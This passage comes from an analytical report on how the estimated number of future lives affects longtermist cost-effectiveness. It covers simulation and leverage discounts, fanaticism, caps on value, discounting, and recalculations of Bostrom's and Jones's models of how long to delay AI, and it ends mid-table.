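F is a guess. Tomasik says it could be close to 100% or below 10^-15, which would put the ceiling anywhere from about 10^10 to above 10^25. Simulations might also contain only one detailed person each, or the people in them might feel nothing. If simulations lasted nearly as long as the civilisation that runs them, very little of their running time would cover a period like ours, and F could be as low as 10^-20. Tomasik finds it hard to be confident that F is that small. He estimates that working on the far future is still about ten million times as valuable as helping in the near term, after allowing for future experiences being more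 intense and harder to influence.

Doubting that we live in a simulation may not restore a large N as easily as doubting the doomsday argument does. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom has put the probability that we live in a simulation at around 20%. That alone would lower N by only a fifth. But Tomasik replies that when many copies of a person face the same choice, they all choose the same way. A near-term good deed then happens once in every simulation, so its value grows with N too.

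Counting every copy gives a ceiling of 5 × 10^16 if there is a 20% chance that simulations are as common as he supposes, and 10^18 if the chance is 1%. The self-indication assumption leads to the same ceilings, because it favours worlds that contain many people in our position. Thomas also accepts that his theory favours worlds with many duplicates of us, which he calls the part he finds least satisfying. So people who use either approach to avoid the doomsday argument have a reason to expect simulations, and can't simply return to 10^58.

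A user who is unsure about these arguments can run the calculation with N capped at 10^16 and again without the cap. The cap hardly matters when assessing a delay to AI on the assumption that there are no other extinction risks, because the reduction in AI risk needed to justify a year's delay is below one in 100 million either way.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a more general discount while discussing Pascal's mugging, a puzzle about tiny chances of vast payoffs. If N people exist, only a few of them can each have sole control over what happens to all the rest. A person picked at random therefore has a chance of at most about k/N of being in that position, where k is a small number. The expected number of people they can save is

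(k / N) × N = k

If the prior probability of being able to save N people is proportional to 1/N, then N cancels out of the expected number of people saved. A claim to be able to save a trillion people then deserves no more weight than a claim to be able to save a million, unless better evidence supports it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and decision theory, named this reduction in probability a leverage penalty.

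His essay *Pascal's Muggle* imagines a physicist who finds simple equations that fit all the telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could create a googolplex of people (10 to the power of 10^100) if humanity survives. A colleague who applies the penalty has to reject the equations despite their fit, because nobody could ever collect enough evidence to overcome a prior of one in a googolplex.

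The multipliers in published estimates are much smaller than that. Yudkowsky uses 10^80 centuries of life as a loose figure for the reachable universe. He calculates a prior chance of about 10^-68 that the hundred billion humans born so far would be responsible for that much life. Offsetting a prior that low takes 226 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. Our eyes send the brain about a million bits a second, so ordinary experience of living on Earth, before anyone has settled space, could easily supply that many. For a future of 10^58 lives, about 153 bits would be enough.

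But this requires taking the evidence at face value. If far more people experience living on an early Earth in simulations than in reality, that experience is only weak evidence of real influence. The leverage penalty then leads back to the simulation discount, so applying both in full would penalise N twice for the same reason. Mogensen's argument from importance overlaps in a similar way.

Like that argument, the penalty changes the probability of making a difference but not the size of the future. Someone unsure about the penalty should ask what evidence connects an action to a lower risk of extinction. Under the penalty, a donation supported only by the size of the stakes has almost no value, however large N is, while an action with strong independent evidence can keep most of its value.

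### The optimizer's curse

When people pick the option with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high, even if each estimate was unbiased, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Suppose that 100 programmes would each save ten lives, and that the errors in estimates of their effects have a standard deviation of three. The highest estimate will be about 17.5 lives on average, so a donor who picks that programme will usually save far fewer lives than estimated. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that the curse also affects informal judgements when people are uncertain and looking for the best option.

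Picking a published figure for N, or a cause, because the number is large tends to select an overestimate. If ten researchers estimate the exponent of N with errors with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, the highest exponent will be nearly eight too high on average.

A common remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, meaning what one would have expected without the estimate, and to shrink rough estimates more. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, illustrates this in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) with a beer-rating website. The site treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the average score of 3.66, so a beer with three five-star reviews gets 3.97, while one with a hundred gets 4.88.

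Karnofsky then considers actions whose usual value is zero, with a standard deviation of one. Someone estimates that a particular action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. Weighting the prior and the estimate by their precision gives an adjusted value of

X / (X² + 1)

This is about 0.1 for X = 10 and about 0.001 for X = 1,000, so larger claims deserve less weight.

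That result depends on using a bell curve for the prior, which makes an action 1,000 times better than usual practically impossible. Estimates of N differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, so it makes more sense to put the bell curve on the exponent, as Karnofsky's method allows. Suppose that the prior for the exponent is 14, with a standard deviation of 3, and a new estimate is 30, with a standard deviation of 6. The prior gets four times the weight:

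(4 × 14 + 30) / 5 = 17.2

The median of N is about 10^17, but the formula uses the mean, which is about 3 × 10^25. The mean is much larger because the exponent is still uncertain by about 2.7 in either direction, and large values dominate the average. Shrinking the exponent therefore reduces the expected number of lives by far less than the median suggests.

The prior is also open to dispute. Karnofsky says the beer site gives no formal justification for using ten extra reviews, and he recalls that its rankings changed dramatically when it apparently used a different number. For a deworming charity, he doesn't know whether the right comparison is other deworming charities, health charities or all charitable spending. The problem is worse for N, because nobody has observed the whole history of a technological civilisation. If the prior in the example were centred on 24 instead of 14, the mean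 would rise by eight orders of magnitude, to about 3 × 10^33. Coverage Critic questions whether such adjustments solve the problem.

Someone unsure which prior to use should report the mean under each of several priors. Shrinkage is easier to defend for an action's effect on extinction risk, because past projects provide at least some record of how often ambitious plans succeed.

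## Choosing how much weight tiny chances and possible people receive

Two people can agree on the number of future lives at stake (N) and on how much an action lowers the chance of extinction, yet disagree about whether the action is worth taking. Multiplying the two numbers assumes that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a billion lives is as good as saving one life for certain. It also assumes that it is a loss if possible people never exist, and that a life in the distant future counts as much as one today. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) takes the standard case for prioritising the far future to rest on expected value and on extinction being very bad. Rejecting any one of these assumptions can change a verdict more than changing N by dozens of orders of magnitude.

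### Betting on a tiny chance

In Pascal's mugging, a puzzle Bostrom published in 2009, a stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal is almost certain that the stranger is lying, but whatever probability he gives the promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. One response is to lower the probability as the reward grows, as the leverage penalty does, but this doesn't help when a tiny probability is well supported.

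Greaves and MacAskill give an example with known odds. You can save a thousand lives for certain, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, but almost certainly the thousand will die and no one will be saved. Fanaticism is the view that however good the sure thing and however small the chance of winning, a large enough prize makes the gamble better.

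Few philosophers defend fanaticism, but Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) argues that rejecting it is worse than accepting it. To the objection that fanaticism is absurd, he replies that people handle small probabilities badly. In studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as with a rate of one in a million, and some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss.

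The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once, so they can't repeat a gamble with a tiny chance of success often enough to be likely to win. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral choices, and that if all of them take good gambles, some will win. This reply is weaker for extinction, because the gambles aren't independent when a million donors try to prevent the same catastrophe and all succeed or fail together.

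Wilkinson's most unusual argument concerns events that nobody can change. On the total view, the value of an outcome counts everything good that ever happens, including life in the Indus Valley 4,000 years ago, and nobody knows exactly how good that life was. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism and considers the gamble no better than the sure thing. Wilkinson shows that if they are uncertain enough about how good life in the Indus Valley was, the gamble comes out better once they include it. This follows from the principle, which almost everyone accepts, that one option is better than another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. Yet the same person knows that if they learned how good life there was, they would go back to thinking the gamble no better, whatever they learned.

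This works only if the uncertainty is extremely wide. Wilkinson uses bell-shaped curves with fat tails, and their spread must be at least the sure payoff divided by the probability of winning. In the example above, that is 1,000 / 10^-12, or 10^15 lives. Uncertainty about ancient history can't be that wide, since only about 10^11 people have lived so far. Wilkinson cites an argument by Tarsney that uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets can be wide enough, at least for probabilities down to about one in a billion.

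### Why every theory has a cost

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of how to weigh tiny chances runs into trouble. In their example, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. You accept, and he offers 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower again. Each trade looks like a good deal because it multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the odds. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and you die that night.

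A theory can respond in only three ways:

- A reckless theory recommends every trade, and so prefers an almost worthless-looking ticket to a sure good. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- A timid theory rejects some trade along the way, even though the prize could be any size and the drop in probability is tiny.
- An intransitive theory approves of every trade but denies that the last ticket is better than the first.

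The proof uses a series of tickets, each offering a larger prize at a slightly lower probability than the one before. Unless a theory is timid, the prize can always be made large enough that each ticket is better than the one before. A finite number of these steps leads from certainty to any probability above zero. If "better than" is transitive, the final ticket is better than the first.

Recklessness makes the published estimates of N irrelevant. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person must also prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite one. Wilkinson accepts a choice of this kind. In his example, $2,000 could either save one life for certain through bednets or fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. He thinks the research is the better option because it has a minute chance of letting infinitely many happy people exist.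 For someone who reasons this way, a one-in-10^100 chance of infinitely many lives outweighs both 30 billion lives and 10^58, so the difference between those estimates doesn't matter.

The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024) responds to the paradox by treating decision theory as a tool that people can set aside when it gives bad results. This is a reasonable way to avoid handing over the wallet, but it also removes the justification for multiplying a small probability by 10^58. It leaves open at what size the multiplication stops being reliable.

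### Ignoring very small probabilities

The simplest timid theory treats every probability below some threshold as zero. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this fails if we describe the outcomes in enough detail. Given a 50% chance of ten happy years, those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. Treating all of those probabilities as zero would make the 50% chance worthless.

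The repaired rule ignores only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. It still gives a strange result, because a chance just below the threshold of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance just above the threshold of creating a single life.

A threshold also makes the value of a donation depend on how many people share the cost. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of careful spending on AI safety has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe. A $10,000 donor's proportional share of that chance is one in ten billion. (Their discussion of individual donors gives the total as $10 billion, but the result fits $1 billion.) With a threshold of one in a million, a single $1 billion grant counts in full, but 100,000 gifts of $10,000 that fund the same work count for nothing.

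Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. They reply that, for society as a whole, the probabilities aren't tiny. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. The $1 billion programme has ten times that chance of making a difference. They admit that the case is less clear for individuals, but suspect that our intuitions about very small probabilities are wrong.

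This reply works better for a small N than for a large one. The one-in-100,000 figure is the chance of averting a catastrophe, but most of a large N comes from futures that are themselves unlikely. If biological people have a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way, the chance that the $1 billion both averts a catastrophe and leads to that future is

10^-5 × 10^-4 = 10^-9

That is a thousand times smaller than the risk of the bicycle ride. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million can therefore accept the case for the programme at N = 10^14, which only requires a stable population on Earth, and reject it at N = 10^32. Such a threshold limits how large an N they can use, even if it doesn't rule out working on extinction risk.

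### Capping the value of the future

Another timid theory keeps every probability but puts an upper limit on how valuable a larger population can be. One way to write this, with C as the cap, is

value of N future lives = N × C / (N + C)

When N is far below C, the value is almost N. When N equals C, it is half of C. When N is far above C, the value is almost C, and further lives add very little.

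The table applies this to the asteroid-deflection system, which costs $20 billion and removes a one-in-two-million risk of extinction. The cap covers only future lives, so the eight billion people now alive count in full.

| Future lives (N) | Cost per life saved, no cap | Cap of 10^12 | Cap of 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^10 | $1.05 million | $1.08 million | $1.05 million |
| 10^12 | $40,000 | $79,000 | $40,000 |
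| 10^14 | $400 | $40,000 | $800 |
| 10^16 | $4 | $40,000 | $400 |
| 10^24 | $0.00000004 | $40,000 | $400 |
| 10^58 | 4 × 10^-42 dollars | $40,000 | $400 |

The cost per life keeps falling as N grows unless there is a cap, in which case it levels off once N is about a hundred times the cap. With a cap of 10^12, the system never matches bednets at $4,000 per life, even if N is 10^58. With a cap of 10^14, it beats them for every N above about 10^13. Someone who believes in a very large future therefore no longer needs an accurate N, but they do need to choose a cap, and the verdict changes at a cap of about 10^13.

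The cap has to apply to each possible future before averaging. In the earlier four-future example, the expected number of lives was 10^42, nearly all from a 0.1% chance of digital minds filling the Milky Way. With a cap of 10^14 on each future, the expected value is about 2.3 × 10^13, and the Milky Way future accounts for less than 0.5% of it. Capping the average instead would give 10^14, more than four times too much.

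A cap also makes it much harder to justify a risky AI project by pointing to a larger future. Suppose again that AI would remove a 10% risk of extinction and make the future ten times larger. Without a cap, building it is worthwhile as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 91%. If the future would contain 10^16 lives without AI and 10^17 with it, a cap of 10^14 lowers that threshold to about 11%, because the extra lives add less than 1% to the value of the future.

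Capping value also has drawbacks. If the cap covered everyone, saving a person today would be worth almost nothing in a universe that was already going to contain 10^24 people. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could become trivial because things had gone well in distant galaxies. Counting living people separately, as the table does, avoids this result for them but not for future people.

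Caps can also produce extreme caution. Suppose a coin toss decides between ten billion happy years and an hour of misery. If ten billion happy years are already close to the cap, raising the prize to 10^80 years isn't worth adding one second to the misery.

Suffering adds a difficulty, because it seems wrong for the trillionth miserable life to matter less than the first. But if someone caps the total value of happy lives at that of 10^14 lives and sets no cap for miserable ones, a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^45 suffering digital minds would outweigh all good futures combined and give them a reason to prefer extinction.

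### Counting people who might never exist

The total view counts N in full, and the simplest person-affecting views set it to zero. Critical-level views fall in between. On these views, a new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a certain level, and it adds only the amount above that level. If the average future life has welfare w and the critical level is k, the number to use in place of N is

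N × (w − k) / w

| View | Share of N that counts | Result if N is 10^14 |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 100% | 10^14 |
| Critical level at 20% of average welfare | 80% | 8 × 10^13 |
| Critical level at 99% of average welfare | 1% | 10^12 |
| Critical level at 120% of average welfare | −20% | −2 × 10^13 |
| Simple person-affecting view | 0% | 0 |

A critical level lowers N by less than a factor of ten unless it is within 10% of average welfare. Its main effect is that it can change the value of survival from positive to negative. If future people's welfare would be slightly below the critical level, a larger population makes survival worse, even though each of those people would be glad to be alive.

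A reader who is unsure which view is right might multiply N by their confidence in the total view, so that 10% confidence turns 10^14 into 10^13. This requires a common scale for comparing values across moral theories, and it lets the theory with the highest stakes dominate. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if people use expected utility to handle moral uncertainty, any credence in a reckless theory makes them reckless too. Someone with 1% confidence in the total view and an N of 10^58 would act almost exactly like a firm believer in it. Another option is to divide a budget among the theories in proportion to how credible each is, which keeps the size of N from deciding the whole budget.

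### Improving lives that will exist anyway

Even if N is set to zero for extinction, it can be above zero for other AI catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill point out that there may be a large future population whether or not a superintelligent system or a permanent tyranny takes control. Actions today would then affect how good those lives are rather than whether they happen.

Suppose that AI carries a 2% risk of extinction and a 1% risk of a lasting tyranny that halves the value of 10^14 future lives. The expected losses are:

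| Catastrophe | Total view | Person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2 × 10^12 lives | 170 million lives |
| Tyranny | equivalent of 5 × 10^11 lives | equivalent of 5 × 10^11 lives |

Extinction is a larger concern than tyranny by a factor of four on the total view, but tyranny is larger by a factor of about 3,000 on the person-affecting view. Someone who holds the person-affecting view has little reason to care whether humanity lasts for a million years, but strong reason to care what those years are like if it does.

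This depends on the kind of person-affecting view. A tyranny would change who meets whom and which children they have, so most people living under it would be different individuals from those who would have lived in freedom. On "wide" views, the two groups can still be compared person by person, and the figures above assume a wide view. On "narrow" views, groups made up of different people can't be compared, which is why Greaves and MacAskill consider narrow views implausible.

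### Whether most people see extinction as uniquely bad

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about the last 1% of humanity. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested a version of his comparison on about 2,500 people in three samples, drawn from the British public, the American public and British students. Participants considered three outcomes, in which a catastrophe kills no one because it never happens, kills 80% of people, or kills everyone. They judged whether the difference in badness was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two.

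Most participants wanted to prevent extinction and ranked it as the worst outcome. But only about a quarter of those who saw the basic version thought that the step from 80% of people dying to everyone dying was larger than the step from nobody dying to 80%. With today's population, the step from nobody to 80% kills 6.6 billion people. The step from 80% to everyone kills another 1.7 billion and prevents N future lives. If survivors of the smaller catastrophe would recover, anyone who counts future lives in full and thinks N is above about five billion should judge the second step to be larger.

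More participants chose it when the researchers asked about the extinction of zebras, when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and when the instructions drew attention to long-term consequences. A clear majority chose it when told that survival would lead to an extremely good future. This suggests that many people had been thinking about the immediate deaths and hadn't considered the future, rather than considering it and giving it no weight. The results show that most people don't count N in full when they first approach the question, but they can't show which moral view is correct.

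### Discounting the future

The formula counts a birth in a million years the same as a birth next year. Pure time preference means giving later welfare less weight simply because it comes later. About 130 million babies are born each year. If births stay at that level and each year's births count for a fraction r less than those of the year before, the total is

effective N = 130 million / r

| Annual discount | Effective N |
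|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6 billion |
| 1% | 13 billion |
| 0.1% | 130 billion |
| 0.01% | 1.3 trillion |
| 0%, if humanity lasts a million years | 130 trillion |

With any of the positive rates, the total hardly changes if humanity lasts for a billion years instead of a million. At 1%, the next hundred years supply 63% of it. Without a discount, and with 10^16 future lives, they supply about one part in a million. (Greaves and Tarsney put the share at one in 100 million, but they allow for only 10^8 lives in the next century, which is less than one year's births.)

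The choice of discount rate can reverse a verdict on AI. In the earlier example with no other extinction risks, a thirty-year delay that halved a 10% risk was worthwhile only if N was above about 29 billion. The delay meets that condition at a discount rate of 0.1% but not at 1%.

Discounting also increases the share of value lost to delay. Without it, reaching a settled universe one year late loses about a billionth of the value, so Bostrom could accept ten million years of delay to cut risk by one percentage point. At a discount rate of 1% a year, everything that arrives a year late loses 1% of its value, so the same cut in risk justifies only about one year of delay.

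A discount limits N less if the population grows quickly. At three children per woman, people could fill the Solar System within 1,800 years. If they did, the later population would add about 300 billion to the effective N even at a discount rate of 1% a year, because it would grow slightly faster than the discount reduces its weight. Large numbers of digital minds could arrive much sooner. A trillion of them running from 2060 onwards, each counted as one life per century, would add about 700 billion.

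The case against pure time preference is that when someone suffers seems no better a reason to discount their suffering than where they suffer. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today counts as much as 21,000 deaths in a thousand years. The same rate would have let a ruler in the third century BC accept the death of everyone alive now to save one of his subjects. Economists discount future money for a separate reason, that richer people gain less from each extra dollar, but this doesn't make richer people's lives less valuable.

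Greaves and MacAskill describe a zero rate as almost a consensus among moral philosophers. Support is weaker among economists, and in one survey 38% of specialists in social discounting agreed with it. Greaves and MacAskill say their argument would fail with even a modest positive rate. They acknowledge that people may owe more to their contemporaries than to strangers in the far future, but doubt that this could justify a discount large enough to matter.

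People are far less patient in practice. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, compared with roughly 5% in models of whole economies. At 33%, the effective N is about 400 million. But these figures describe how people trade off benefits to themselves over time. Someone who would rather have a dollar today than two dollars in three years hasn't judged that future people matter less.

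Extinction risk provides a better reason to discount, because people who might never be born should count only in proportion to their chance of existing. Growiec and Prettner model a family line that faces a constant chance M of human extinction in each period. One person's death matters less to the family's future than extinction does, because children can replace those who die. If births equal deaths, the discount rate is M. An annual extinction risk of 0.1% therefore gives the same effective N as a 0.1% discount, about 130 billion.

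A higher risk of extinction makes people less willing to invest in avoiding it, which has been called a paradox. The numbers here follow the same pattern. Permanently halving an annual risk of 0.1% adds 130 billion future lives, while halving a risk of 1% adds only 13 billion.

Unlike pure time preference, this discount should fall if the world becomes safer. It also makes the same correction as the adjustment for background risk, so anyone who has already reduced N for later catastrophes would count that risk twice by also discounting for extinction.

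## Recalculating published AI verdicts with different multipliers

Some published calculations reach a verdict on AI by counting only people alive today, or by giving future people very little weight. Adding future lives to these calculations shows which verdicts depend on that choice. The recalculated figures in this section are this report's own. Unless stated otherwise, they assume that 8.3 billion people are alive now and that future lives last 80 years, and they keep the other inputs as published.

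### Launching superintelligence now or never

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asks what would be best for people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since everyone now alive will die within decades without it. The average person has about 40 years left. If a superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it today, with a chance x of killing everyone at once, raises life expectancy if

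(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%.

Nearly all of that tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to each life, the break-even risk would be 33%. Bostrom's formula also accounts for quality of life. If life became twice as good, the break-even risk would rise from 97% to 98.6% in the 1,400-year case and from 33% to 67% in the 20-year case. He later uses an estimate from health economics to account for people valuing extra years less the more they already have. In this simple choice, that adjustment lowers the 97% only to 93% (recalculated).

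Now add N future people whose lives AI leaves unchanged. With P for the number of people alive today, launching gives more years of life in expectation if

(1 − x) × (1,400P + 80N) > 40P + 80N

so the break-even risk is

x = 1,360P / (1,400P + 80N)

The table gives this figure and two variations. In one, AI also removes a 10% risk of extinction from other causes. In the other, AI lengthens every future life to 1,400 years without changing the number of births.

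| Future lives (N) | Only people now alive live longer | AI also removes a 10% extinction risk | Future people live 1,400 years too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 10^10 | 91% | 92% | 96% |
| 10^11 | 58% | 62% | 95% |
| 10^12 | 12% | 21% | 94% |
| 10^14 | 0.14% | 10% | 94% |
| 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^-11 % | 10% | 94% |

In the first of these cases, 8.3 billion people gain and everyone who would ever have lived bears the risk, so the threshold falls as N grows. It is still 81% at 30 billion future lives, which is close to the lowest published estimate, and falls to 50% at about 140 billion and 10% at about 1.3 trillion. On this calculation, someone who expects birth rates to stay low could therefore accept a very high risk even if they count future people in full.

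In the last column, N hardly matters, because AI improves future lives in nearly the same proportion as present ones. But the column makes the strong assumption that population can grow as lives get longer. At today's 130 million births a year, 80-year lives give a population of about 10 billion, while 1,400-year lives give about 180 billion. If land or energy kept the population at 10 billion, longer lives would mean fewer births, and the total number of years lived would stay about the same. On a view that counts years of life, the break-even risk would then be close to the figures for the case where only people now alive benefit. So the difference between 0.14% and 94% at N = 10^14 depends on whether longer lives increase the total number of years lived.

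### How long to wait

Bostrom's more useful models ask when to launch. The simplest assumes that the living die at a constant rate until launch and that safety research cuts the risk from AI by the same fraction every year. The best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p is the risk if people launched today, r is the rate at which the risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The formula amounts to a simple rule, which is to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

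(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the rule is to launch once the risk falls to about 19%. Reaching that level takes eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and about nine years if it starts at 50%.

Bostrom finds that the best delay before launch is usually less than ten years. Long waits make sense only if the risk starts very high and falls at a moderate to slow pace, because a short wait is enough when the risk falls quickly and waiting achieves little when it hardly falls. If the initial risk is extreme and safety research makes no progress, never launching is best in the model.

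Other adjustments change the timing without changing this pattern. A discount rate of 3% a year favours a later launch, because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that AI would add. But if life after AI would be much better, the same discount favours an earlier launch, since people would be impatient for it to start. Giving priority to the worst off also favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

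Bostrom then divides the wait into two phases, before and after a system capable of general intelligence exists. He expects progress on safety to be very fast in the first weeks or months of the second phase, when researchers can test the actual system, fairly fast for about a year after that, and then much slower. In this model, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years once the system exists, and sometimes also to speed up the first phase. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a further version, researchers run a new safety test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and launch early or late depending on the results.

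The simplest timing model can also include future lives. The table assumes an initial 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, plus a 0.1% annual risk that something else ends humanity's future while people wait for AI.

| Future lives (N) | Best waiting time (recalculated) | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months | 19% |
| 10^10 | 1.2 years | 18% |
| 10^11 | 5 years | 12% |
| 10^12 | 19 years | 2.7% |
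| 10^14 | 29 years | 1% |
| 10^24 | 29 years | 0.9% |

The wait levels off at 29 years, when another year of research would remove about as much AI risk as the year would add from other sources. Without those other risks, the wait would be about 80 years at N = 10^14, and most people now alive would be dead by then. Bostrom's case for pausing late holds at any N, because it depends on when a month of waiting adds the most safety, and future people benefit from that safety too.

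The top row assumes a constant death rate of 1/40 a year, an assumption unrelated to the number of future people. At that rate, 2.5% of the population, or about 207 million people, die each year. Bostrom's count of deaths, used earlier, is 62 million a year, or 0.75%. The two differ because most people are fairly young. They have about 40 years left on average, but few will die in the next decade. The model therefore overstates the deaths from a short delay more than threefold.

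With a death rate of 0.75%, the rule's threshold for launching falls from a 19% risk to 6%, and the wait from a 20% starting risk grows from eight months to about eleven years. (The true wait is somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.) So even with N at zero, this model supports a much longer delay than it does with its published inputs.

### Objections to leaving out future people

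Bostrom states these limits himself. He sets aside digital minds and the simulation argument, leaves the analysis that counts future generations for later work, and says that the results don't by themselves support any policy. He also notes that a pause could backfire by coming too early, driving development into secret or military programmes, letting unused computing power build up, or turning into a permanent ban.

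The mathematician Olle Häggström does not accept this as a defence. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls it a motte-and-bailey, meaning that the paper makes a bold case for speed and offers a modest position to retreat to when challenged. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and postpone the one that includes future generations. He also objects that the model counts people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. He expects most people would reject even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in exchange for living to 1,000. In his view, nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

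Critics in online discussions of the paper added that existing people care about their children and about humanity's survival, so a calculation for existing people shouldn't treat them as indifferent to extinction. Bostrom answered that the paper does consider concern for relatives, which might lead an old person to favour delay for a grandchild's sake and a young person to favour speed for a grandparent's. He agreed that people may also want humanity to continue, and said this would need a separate analysis. He said that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a sensible moral outlook, and that philosophers often work out what a single position implies.

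The model can show how strong such a preference would have to be. If each living person values humanity's survival as much as y extra years of their own life, the break-even risk becomes 1,360 / (1,400 + y). A person who values humanity's survival as much as their own remaining 40 years would still break even at a 94% risk. To lower the threshold to 10%, y has to be about 12,000 years (recalculated). Few people would describe their concern for posterity that way, which suggests that the disagreement is at least as much about the value of the 1,400 years. Anyone who would refuse a 1% risk for a life of that length values it at far less than 35 times their remaining 40 years.

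Another critic pointed out that the model assigns the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a scheme that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. The paper allows this reading in a footnote, which notes that the risk could stand for the expected share of people killed. Most people would find the scheme monstrous, yet anyone who cares about future generations should prefer it to the gamble, because the survivors could have descendants.

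Bostrom replied that 97% is the point at which life expectancy stops rising, and that he never meant it as an acceptable risk. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. The recalculation supports the critic's ranking, because at N = 10^11 the gamble loses about 93% of all expected years of life, while the scheme loses none. So a large N can't explain what is wrong with the scheme. That explanation has to come from rights, fairness or consent, which the formula leaves out.

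The simplest timing model recommends launching AI when risk falls to a particular level, so people who run it a year later, with less risk remaining, get the same launch date. This model therefore avoids a further objection, that AI would be postponed forever because each year's population would run the model again and get the same advice to wait. Bostrom does describe how delay could become endless if the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, since their successors may make the same choice.

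Some critics also proposed extending lives through medicine instead of superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that this would justify a longer wait. If ordinary medicine gave everyone 200 years, the 97% would fall only to 86% (recalculated), but people could wait for safer AI and still expect to be alive when it came.

### Trading extinction risk for growth

The economist Charles Jones starts from consumption instead of lifespan. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, society decides how long to run an AI that raises living standards by 10% a year and has a constant chance of ending the world. (A journal version followed, *The AI Dilemma* (2024); the figures here come from the working paper.)

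The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones measures this with

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

where c is consumption, ū is a constant that makes life better than death, and γ says how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. When γ is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm and well-being can rise without limit. When γ is above 1, well-being can never exceed ū, even with infinite consumption.

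People should run the AI until the value of a year of life, divided by yearly consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk of extinction. In the United States, a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and yearly consumption is $40,000, so the first ratio is about 6. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the AI should run until that ratio reaches 10. If γ is 1, this takes 40 years, makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it takes four and a half years and carries a 4% chance. If the annual risk is 2%, the AI should never run, because the target ratio falls to 5 and the current ratio is already higher.

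The size of the population cancels out of this model because everyone who shares the growth also shares the risk, so changing N does not change the result. The rate at which people discount the future also cancels out.

Jones's second model compares the world with and without AI over time, and treats the risk as a single event at the start. Its results for the highest risk worth taking are:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
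|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Unless γ is close to 1, even infinite wealth justifies only a small existential risk. Halving the death rate justifies a much larger one, because the limit on how much wealth can add to well-being doesn't apply to longer lives.

This model gives future generations little weight. After allowing for births, deaths and discounting, each future year counts 2% less than the one before. The total is 50 years for each person now alive, only slightly more than the 40 years each has left in Bostrom's model. The next table replaces those 50 years with 40 years for each living person plus N future lives of 80 years, which thin out over time as they do in Jones's equations. It uses the case in which AI brings infinite consumption and does not change the death rate.

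| Future lives (N) | Highest risk worth taking, γ = 1.01 (recalculated) | The same, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
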